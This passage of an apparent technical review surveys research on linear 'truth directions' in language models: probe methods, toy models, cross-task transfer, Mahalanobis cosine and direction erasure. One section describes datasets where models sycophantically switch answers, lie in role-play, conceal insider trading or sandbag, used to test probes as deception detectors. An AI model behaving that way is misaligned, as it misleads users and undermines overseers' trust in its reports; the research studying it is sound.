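3. It trains a second linear classifier on the individual tokens with their new labels.

The probe has one direction each for "true", "false" and "neither", and a final step combines their scores into probabilities. It did better than the two-class probes both on its own topic and on others. Part of this advantage comes from an uneven comparison, because the probe was trained on examples of "neither" and the two-class probes were not. However, another three-class probe, which read only the last token, transferred less well to other topics.

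The "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, from which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that models do not represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one line. But directions that each separate one class from all the others could fail to be opposites even if models did represent truth and falsehood that way. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures truth and the second measures how unfamiliar the names are. Put true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3). With equal numbers in each class, the difference-in-means direction from everything else to "true" is (1.5, −1.5), and the one to "false" is (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are perpendicular, although true and false statements lie at opposite ends of one axis. The widest-gap method that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's classifiers build on gives directions with a cosine of −0.8 in this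 example, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's evidence for a third signal is stronger than their evidence against a single truth axis. It is less clear what the third signal represents. It could indicate that nothing the model learned supports either the statement or its negation, or it could simply be a response to unfamiliar strings of letters. The researchers acknowledge that invented names are a stand-in for missing knowledge and that the results need checking on more natural examples.

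Their interventions also gave a different ranking of methods from Marks and Tegmark's. Each intervention shifted the activation just before a statement's ending, and the measure was how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. At the strongest setting, the normalised effect was 0.44 for their probe's "true" direction, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for difference-in-means. Marks and Tegmark had measured whether a model labels a finished statement TRUE, so the best direction for changing that label may not be the best one for changing which fact the model states.

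### How prediction could produce a truth feature

It is not obvious why a model that learns only to predict text would represent truth separately from probability. Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false statements near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also write that the Earth is flat.

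Their evidence for this pattern in real text is limited. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events with certain labels as false, and two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But "false" here means that, according to the article, the event did not happen. An article that correctly reports the cancellation of a summit therefore contains a "false" event without saying anything untrue.

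Their toy model shows how the pattern could produce a truth feature. Each training example has four tokens, for instance "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both capitals are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible capitals, noticing whether the first pair is correct reduces the model's average loss on the second capital by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

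This is 1 bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The truth feature emerged even at 99%, after about 7,500 training batches, although the model had memorised the capitals within the first 1,000.

The mechanism compares the capital the model predicts with the one in the text. In simplified form, each country name subtracts that country's vector from a running sum, and each capital adds its country's vector. "France, Paris" gives −France + France, which is zero. "France, Rome" gives −France + Italy, which has length √2 if the country vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

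A linear probe cannot yet use this difference in length to separate true pairs from false ones. The transformer then rescales each activation to a fixed length. Suppose every activation also contains a constant component of 1, perpendicular to the country vectors. A true pair has a total length of 1, so its constant component stays at 1 after rescaling. A false pair has a total length of √3, so its constant component shrinks to 1/√3, or about 0.58. A linear probe can now separate the two. Rescaling also makes the model more confident after a true pair, because it amplifies the model's prediction for the second capital.

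Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B behaved like their toy model in one respect. When two false sentences preceded a factual sentence, the probability of the correct ending was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations tended to raise the probability again. This fits the idea that models use the truth of earlier text to predict what comes next, but it does not show that Llama computes truth by the toy model's mechanism. The toy model has only one type of fact. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on natural sentences, they used one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left generalisation between relations to future work. They therefore explain how a truth feature could arise within a domain, but not why one direction would work across domains.

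### True or commonly believed

In the toy model, the "true" capital is whichever one usually follows a country in the training data. If a real model learned truth this way, it could treat a popular myth as true. For example, if the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains appeared more often in the training text than its correction, the model would learn to predict the myth and would treat a writer who corrected it as unreliable.

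*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also lists commonly held belief among the properties a truth probe might detect. Negated sentences don't help distinguish truth from common belief, because "Paris is not in Japan" is both true and widely believed.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish belief from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate false claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false even by the standards of that era. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to a truth probe's direction. But a model can represent what people once believed and still fail to separate truth from what most people believe today.

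Haller and colleagues provide a more direct test with TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Their nonlinear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on it in Llama 3.1 8B, so the activations contain some information that distinguishes correct answers from popular errors. But that probe was trained on TruthfulQA answers, so its score does not show how well a probe trained only on city statements would perform when truth and common belief conflict.

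Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues on logical grounds that no probe can match truth on every sentence. The argument adapts Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. One example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE", which is false if the probe labels it true and true if the probe labels it false. Allowing a score of one half helps with the ordinary liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", but a sentence that claims to score below one half brings the contradiction back. A small probe that Jansma trained on Qwen3.5-4B classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to paradoxical ones. The argument rules out a perfect truth detector for all of English, but Marks and Tegmark's claim concerns simple, uncontroversial factual statements, and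 Jansma accepts that single-direction probes work surprisingly well in simple cases. The objection applies equally to nonlinear probes, so it gives no reason to doubt that a model represents the truth of ordinary statements linearly.

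## Transfer from simple statements to other tasks, 2024–2026

Most of the evidence so far on truth directions comes from short statements like "Paris is in France". People mostly use language models for other tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents and solving problems, and a truth direction would be more useful if it also worked on those. Researchers have reported evidence for and against such transfer, partly because they have not all measured the same thing.

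### Training on 41 datasets instead of one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that earlier probes transferred badly because each had learned patterns specific to a single dataset. A probe's hyperplane is the boundary where its score is zero, so a universal hyperplane requires all tasks to share a cut-off as well as a direction.

The researchers collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, and gave the model each question with a correct or incorrect answer. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks, including reading comprehension, film reviews and paraphrases. They held out the other eight datasets, which covered three tasks, namely short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion.

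These probes used the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, at the last token rather than the residual stream. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the main model, has 1,024 heads. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each head, picked the heads whose probes did best on each training dataset, and joined those heads' outputs into one long vector for the final probe. Probes on the residual stream were at least 3 percentage points less accurate.

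| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the eight held-out datasets | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the eight held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference-in-means | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |
| Asking the model, without training | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

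The logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA lost 28 points on the other datasets and did worse than asking the model. Training on 41 datasets brought both probes to about 70%. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. In Mistral-7B, the difference-in-means probe reached 77.1%, almost 13 points more than either asking the model or using the probability it gave to each answer.

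A misplaced cut-off may explain part of the single-dataset failure. The difference-in-means probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 49.6% and 53.1% on every held-out dataset, and exactly 50% on one of them. A probe that gave almost every example the same label would get similar scores. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy, not AUROC, so their results don't show whether the cut-off was misplaced.

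The held-out tasks also partly overlapped with the training tasks. Two of the held-out question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, appeared in training in a version with longer answers. GPT-4 wrote the incorrect answers for these sets and the false summaries, while the correct ones came from the original datasets, so a probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. Logistic regression identified false summaries with 64% and 81% accuracy when the summary datasets were held out, and with 90% and 96% accuracy when they were included in training. A stylistic cue is one possible explanation for this increase, but it cannot explain all the results, because the best held-out result, 83%, was on SciQ, a set of science questions whose wrong answers came with the dataset.

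"Correct" also means different things in different tasks. In sentence completion, the correct ending is the one that best fits the story, so correctness there is closer to plausibility than to truth. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that correct answers to many tasks share a direction, but that direction may not represent truth.

### Probes for the model's own answers

The main evidence against a shared direction comes from experiments in which models wrote the answers themselves. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely, checked the answers, and trained linear probes to predict which were wrong. Their ten datasets included trivia, maths problems, film reviews and questions about what a pronoun refers to.

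A probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the last token of the answer itself raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

Even at this token, the probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they were no better than an estimate based on the model's own output scores, which is a harder baseline to beat than chance. On TriviaQA, for example, the lowest score that Mistral gave to any token in its answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would be well above chance (0.5) but would predict errors less well than that score.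 Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied the directions behind such failures to transfer. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had another language model mark the answers. Three of their seven datasets (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA) test general knowledge. The others contain questions about a passage (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ), simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) and harder maths problems (GSM8K). Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets, but not to or from the biology and maths datasets.

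In Qwen, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. That term is too strong for pairs near 0.5, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, much smaller than the angle between two random directions. The directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer. It also ignores how the activations vary, which a later measure takes into account.

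*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared correctness directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few coordinates as possible. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes' coordinates overlapped by less than 15%. This does not by itself show that the tasks have separate directions, because two sparse probes for the same feature can also use different coordinates. When several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep some and drop the others.

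To see whether more varied training data would help, they trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially whichever dataset was held out. They then used labelled examples from the held-out dataset to find the best weighted sum of the six separate directions, but this also fell short of a probe trained on that dataset. A nonlinear classifier made of 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe.

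Azizian and colleagues also gave a less convincing argument that the directions are nearly perpendicular. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate directions, and only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. They took this as confirmation because they reasoned that overlapping directions would interfere with each other when added. But if all seven directions were identical, their sum would point the same way and rank answers just as well. The result is therefore evidence against opposing directions, but not against overlapping ones.

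The researchers also tested how poor transfer would affect someone using a probe to filter answers. On an unseen task, probes with their default cut-off accepted an average of 52% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones, so some information carried over. But in a fifth of the tests, they accepted at least 69% of wrong answers. The researchers also used conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off from labelled examples, with the aim of accepting at most 30% of wrong answers. The average fell to 25%, but the rate was still 47% or more in the worst fifth of tests. A stricter version designed for several tasks accepted an average of 9% of wrong answers, but only 24% of correct ones.

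### Difficult questions and false statements

Both Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues study output correctness, so their results do not directly contradict those on input truth. A probe for output correctness can rely on signs that a question is difficult, and Orgad and colleagues' results show that such signs exist. A probe applied at the last token of the question predicted whether Mistral-7B-Instruct's answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on maths. The model had not yet produced any answer, so the probe could not have been detecting whether the answer was true.

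Signs of difficulty probably differ between tasks. A trivia question may be hard because it concerns an obscure person, and a maths problem because it has many steps. A probe that relies on one of these signs would fail on the other task, even if the model had a single direction for the truth of finished statements. This matters less in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because they supplied the answers themselves, and whether a supplied answer is correct does not depend on how hard the question is. This may be one reason training on varied data helped them. They also had 41 training datasets, compared with six for Azizian and colleagues.

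### From statements to questions

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* connects the two lines of research by training probes on simple statements and testing them on questions that a model answered itself. The researchers first trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions, using one layer per model. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
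|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

They conclude that only more capable models have consistent truth directions. The trend is clear, but the pass mark is very low. A probe that guessed would pass on about half the topics. If the topics were independent, it would pass on at least four of the six 34% of the time, so the results for the 13B and 8B models are weak evidence of consistent directions. Scores of zero and six would each occur less than 2% of the time. The zero for Llama-2-7B therefore suggests that the relevant direction was consistently reversed, as it would be if t_P were stronger than t_G, rather than absent.

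Another problem is that the researchers used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, a few layers before the depth at which Poulis and colleagues saw good transfer to negated statements in the instruction-tuned version. At that depth, the 8B model might have passed on the two topics it failed.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics and tested them on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. One test set had 2,850 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, each with one right and one wrong answer. The other had TriviaQA questions, each with 20 answers generated by the model. The probes transferred to both sets, although the researchers describe this transfer as weaker than the transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions. Transfer generally improved when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, getting three of the five examples wrong made almost no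 difference, so the probes were apparently responding to the final answer rather than to the accuracy of the whole prompt.

Probes trained on statements did better on MMLU than most probes trained on MMLU itself. This may be because the MMLU probes had only about 4,000 question-answer pairs to train on.

In the TriviaQA test, probes for the truth of inputs were modestly useful for identifying correct outputs, so input truth and output correctness must have something in common, at least for factual recall. Of Llama's answers, 55.3% were correct. The best probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones.

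### Counting and arithmetic

MMLU questions differ from simple statements in many ways, so a drop in performance on them is hard to explain. Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks, keeping the subject matter the same and varying the number of steps needed to check a statement.

| Task | Example, some shortened |
|---|---|
| One city | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
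| Conjunction | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Double counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
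| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. |

The false equations were off by at most 10 so that they would not be obviously wrong. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where polarity no longer causes transfer to fail.

A probe trained on statements about single cities worked well on negations, conjunctions and lists of two cities, but not on longer lists. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model checks a two-city list as two separate facts, without counting. In support of this, the truth of two-city lists became decodable at about the same depth as the truth of conjunctions, and that of longer lists at a greater depth.

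A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The two tasks use the same template and differ only in list length, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the gap.

Statement length is a possible confound because the statements get longer as the tasks get harder, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. One of their additional experiments makes length a less likely explanation. They trained and tested probes on lists of each length from two to five cities. The AUROC fell from about 1.0 for two cities to about 0.8 for three, then hardly changed. If length were the main problem, the AUROC should have kept falling as the lists grew. The sudden drop fits better with the idea that the model has to start counting at three cities.

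The arithmetic results follow a similar pattern. A probe trained on equations with one operation did well on other one-operation equations, much worse on those with two operations, and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. The one-operation probe transferred better to geography than to longer equations, averaging 0.96 on the three tasks with single cities, negations and conjunctions. In these experiments, the number of steps predicted transfer better than the subject matter did.

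This result also differs from Azizian and colleagues' finding that probes for maths problems remained isolated from those for general knowledge. The two are compatible because this result concerns whether a stated equation is true, while theirs concerns whether the model solved a problem correctly.

Poulis and colleagues also plotted the activations along each task's own truth direction, and found that true and false statements overlapped more as the tasks became harder. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in the activations for single cities but only 1.1% for five-city lists. However, it accounted for only 1.0% for one-operation equations, where the probe worked well, so a small share of the variance does not mean truth is hard to decode.

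### Asking the model to judge

Most researchers who study input truth give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that begins "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:". They found that adding the question changed the truth direction. For single cities, negations and conjunctions, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular at many layers. Differently worded questions gave directions similar to one another.

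A probe trained on bare statements was unreliable when the prompt contained a question. Probes for arithmetic lost some accuracy, those for single cities and negations failed badly at certain layers, and those for counting did much worse throughout.

The question also improved some transfers. It raised the average AUROC of one-operation probes on the three simple city tasks from 0.96 to 1.0, and that of two-operation probes, which had transferred weakly, to 0.96. Transfer to counting stayed poor. The improvement varied by model family, and in the Gemma models the question mainly helped probes trained on counting tasks classify simpler city statements.

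Several control experiments narrow down the cause. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon hardly changed the directions. Dropping the word "Answer" but keeping the question gave directions close to those for bare statements. Replacing the question with nonsense ("Green table running bright.") but keeping "Answer:" changed the directions less than the real question did and did not improve transfer. The full effect therefore requires both the question and the cue to answer it.

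One possible explanation for the better transfer is that the probe detects something different after "Answer:", namely that the model is about to output "yes". That signal would be the same for a true sum and a true statement about a city. Marks and Tegmark had found that activations just before an answer contain the model's finished prediction. If the probe detects this prediction, people would learn little from it that they could not learn by reading the model's answer. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so their data cannot confirm this explanation. The four models they tested had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models or models trained to reason step by step might handle counting differently.

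### Why a transfer can fail

A probe may fail to transfer because the model never computed whether the new statements were true, or because the model encodes the result at another token, at another layer or in a nonlinear form. The probe may also have learned a cue that correlates with truth only in its training task. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by training a new probe on the new task and by prompting the model to classify the statements as true or false.

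| Explanation | New probe trained on the new task | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not compute the answer | Poor | Poor |
| The model encodes the answer elsewhere | Poor | Good |
| The original probe learned a task-specific cue | Good | Usually good |

The five-city lists involve more than one of these problems. The new probe's AUROC of 0.82 is well below the 1.0 for two-city lists, so the model either did not always count correctly or encoded part of the result elsewhere. The two-city direction reached only 0.57, and this further drop is a failure of that direction, since the same activations contained a better one. For three-operation equations, even a new probe reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. A failure to transfer to these equations is therefore weak evidence about whether truth has a shared direction.

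Orgad and colleagues showed, by moving their probes to the answer token, that the choice of token can greatly affect how well a probe works. But that choice can't explain why their probes failed to transfer to other tasks, because those probes read the answer token and worked well on the tasks they were trained on.

When a new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the old probe may have learned a task-specific cue, or the model may represent truth separately for each task. Training on more varied tasks can help distinguish these possibilities. If the model has a shared truth direction, variety should make task-specific cues less useful and improve performance on unseen tasks. Liu and colleagues found this improvement with supplied answers, while Azizian and colleagues found that training on six other tasks did not close the gap for the models' own answers. Both results could hold if models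 have a shared truth direction as well as task-specific ones.

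## General and domain-specific truth directions side by side, 2026

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that language models have some truth directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. If so, the studies that found transfer and those that found none could both be right. A probe trained on a single domain may learn a mixture of these directions.

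On this view, a model may have a general truth direction even when a probe fails to transfer, because the probe may have missed it. For example, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones at a layer where t_G worked for both. Narrower directions may also exist in the same activations when a probe does transfer.

### Five types of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built a dataset with five types of truth.

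| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c. | If a = b and b = c, then a is never equal to c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": This is not wrong. | "I told the jury the correct information": This is wrong. |

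Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the statements except the ethical ones. It generated true claims, then made each one false by adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information. The researchers removed ambiguous claims by hand, leaving about 1,200 statements per type. They took 4,000 ethical examples from an existing collection of short descriptions of everyday actions. For the other four types, they presented each statement as the model's own reply to "Please tell me a fact."

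This procedure puts "not" only in false claims, so the word is a clue to falsehood in four of the five datasets, and a probe trained on one of them could use that clue in another. The ethical examples are a useful check because "This is not wrong" is correct for some actions and incorrect for others.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Ying and colleagues built their sycophancy dataset from science and maths questions in MMLU in three steps:

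1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question without any context and recorded its answer as its belief.
2. They asked again, adding an invented biography of an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who named an answer.
3. They labelled a response as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. They paired it with an honest response, in which the same expert named the model's original answer and the model gave it.

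Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident. Calling these responses lies assumes that the model still holds its original view, but an expert's disagreement might have changed that view. The pairing also creates a confound because the model agrees with the user in both versions. A probe trained on these pairs could therefore be detecting that the user's answer conflicts with the model's own.

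The expectation-inverted dataset puts the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the false statements as honest and the true ones as lies. They also used three existing deception tests, in which a model lies in a role-play, conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

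### Which probes transfer

The main experiments use logistic regression on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging the activations over the tokens of the model's reply.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | Same domain, held-out examples | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| One of the five types | Sycophancy and expectation-inverted | About 0.55 |
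| Sycophancy | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | The five types | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the others and to some of the deception tests. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the kind of probe by how well probes transferred among the five types, so those scores are slightly too high. Poulis and colleagues note that the five types are similarly difficult, so the success does not show that a direction would also work on harder statements. The sycophancy questions include university mathematics, which may have contributed to the probes' failure on them.

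The failure on the expectation-inverted set needs a different explanation, because its statements are simple. A probe that detected literal truth would rank the "lies" above the "honest" statements and have an AUROC near 0, while one that detected whether a statement met the user's expectation would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they did neither reliably. In the opposite direction, some information did carry over, but with the labels reversed. Flipping the probe's sign would raise its AUROC on the five types from 0.28 to 0.72.

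A probe for literal truth could not do well on every dataset, because the statements that count as honest in the expectation-inverted set are false. The joint probe, trained on all domains together, must therefore use another feature, such as whether a statement fits what the user expects, or combine different signals for different domains.

### Why joint success does not show a shared feature

The joint probe's success shows that some direction classifies all the training domains well. In this sense, general truth directions exist, as Ying and colleagues conclude. But such a direction would exist even if no two domains shared a truth feature.

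Suppose each of k domains has its own truth direction v_i, perpendicular to all the others. The centred activation of a statement in domain i is τv_i, where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let the joint probe use the sum of the directions, w = v_1 + … + v_k. Its scores are

training domain i: w · τv_i = τ|v_i|²

new domain with its own perpendicular direction: w · τv_new = 0

The first score always has the same sign as τ, because every other term in the sum is perpendicular to v_i and contributes nothing. The probe therefore classifies statements from every training domain correctly, but does no better than chance on a new domain.

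With real activations, the sum also picks up noise from the other domains' directions, but this may hurt performance only slightly. Suppose there are ten domains, and in each domain the average true activation and the average false activation are each four standard deviations of noise from their midpoint. A separate probe for each domain would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1, and the sum would reach 0.96. Summing Azizian and colleagues' seven task probes also worked about as well as joint training.

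Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied two kinds of sycophancy, factual and opinion, in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. The model first corrects a false claim in the factual conversations, or declines to endorse the user's view in the opinion ones, and the user objects. The response is sycophantic if the model gives in. The researchers trained probes on each kind and on an equal mix of both, and compared the difference-in-means directions for the two kinds.

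| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe tested on opinions | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Opinion probe tested on facts | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Joint probe tested on facts | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Joint probe tested on opinions | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Cosine between the two directions | −0.11 | 0.84 |

The joint probe does well in both models, but judging by the transfer scores, the two kinds of sycophancy appear to share most of their direction only in Gemma.

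Transfer from one domain to another is better evidence that their directions overlap, because a probe trained only on domain i cannot add up directions from other domains. If its direction is v_i, its score in domain j is τ(v_i · v_j), which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. The 0.99 transfer from definitional to empirical statements therefore requires some overlap. The shared part could still be a confound, such as plausibility or the word "not". The ethical examples make "not" an unlikely explanation for all the transfer, but they do not rule out plausibility.

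The corresponding test for a joint probe is to leave one domain out of training. Researchers train a classifier on every dataset except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which applies this method to detectors of malicious prompts, describes it as an established protocol. A probe that only summed unrelated directions would score about 0.5 on the left-out domain, while one that had found a shared feature should do better.

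In the earlier leave-out experiments, Liu and colleagues' probes generalized moderately well to unseen tasks, while Azizian and colleagues' probes lost much of their performance. A failure on a left-out domain is less conclusive than a success, because the training domains may share a shortcut that the probe learns instead of truth.

### Comparing probes by their scores

Ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading because it gives every dimension of the activation space equal weight. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and two probes can differ greatly along the latter without giving different answers. In Ying and colleagues' data, activations have 8,192 coordinates, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100 dimensions. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights directions by how much the test data vary along them:

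cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a variance of 100 for the first and 1 for the second. Let the probes be w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5). Then

ordinary cosine = (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

Mahalanobis cosine = (100 − 25) / (100 + 25) = 0.60

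The two probes' scores tend to rise and fall together, even though the probes are nearly opposite by ordinary cosine. This is because both give the first coordinate weights of the same sign, and that coordinate's standard deviation is ten times the second's. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Ying and colleagues plotted each transferred probe's AUROC against its Mahalanobis cosine with a probe trained on the test domain. A linear fit explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly, such as definitional and empirical truth. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that two tasks have separate truth features. This weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, though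 the transfer failures they measured still need explaining.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later explained why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false test statements, divided by the standard deviation within each class. If the classes are of equal size and the scores follow bell curves, then

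AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation for the cosine assumes that the best possible probe separates the classes very well.

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities rise quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. In the same study, the relationship also held for tasks unrelated to truth, with an R² of 0.98 for classifying text by gender and 0.94 for standard language tasks such as sorting film reviews. R² fell to 0.79 on the truth datasets when the comparison used difference-in-means probes, which are usually further from the best possible classifier.

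The measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the test domain. Researchers who have those labels could measure the AUROC directly.

### Erasing truth directions

To show that general and narrow directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and checked what a probe could still learn. Their procedure, Stratified INLP, builds on an older method called iterative nullspace projection:

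1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Remove this direction from every activation h by replacing h with h − (v · h)v.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to the previous ones.
4. Repeat the process with smaller groups of domains, to remove directions that only some domains share.
5. Train probes on one domain at a time, using what remains.

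The first five directions found from all domains together were accurate in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues found four more for each domain. Most of these were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in others. The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions they removed, giving 14 in the main text and 21 or 22 in the appendix.

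The general directions from this procedure may again be sums of narrower ones, since it starts with joint training. We also can't infer how many truth features a model has from the number of directions the procedure finds. In the earlier example with Paris and Tokyo, changing a statement from false to true always shifted its activation by (3, −1), so there was only one truth feature. The logistic direction was (1, −1). Removing it leaves only the sum of the two coordinates, which is 5 and 9 for the true statements and 3 and 7 for the false ones. A second probe could use this sum to rank true above false with an AUROC of 0.75. Iterative projection would then have found two perpendicular "truth directions" for this one feature.

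Removing (3, −1) instead would leave no direction that separates true from false statements, because what remains is proportional to the first coordinate plus three times the second, and that sum takes the values 7 and 15 for both groups. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that iterative projection is not ideal for erasing a concept, and say they used it because it produces several accurate directions.

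To study directions of intermediate generality, researchers used LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one type of truth, such as definitional truth, then trained new probes on the altered activations and tested them on every domain. Probes for the erased type fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, while probes for the other types still classified their own domains almost perfectly. These other probes transferred to some of the remaining domains but not others, depending on which type had been erased.

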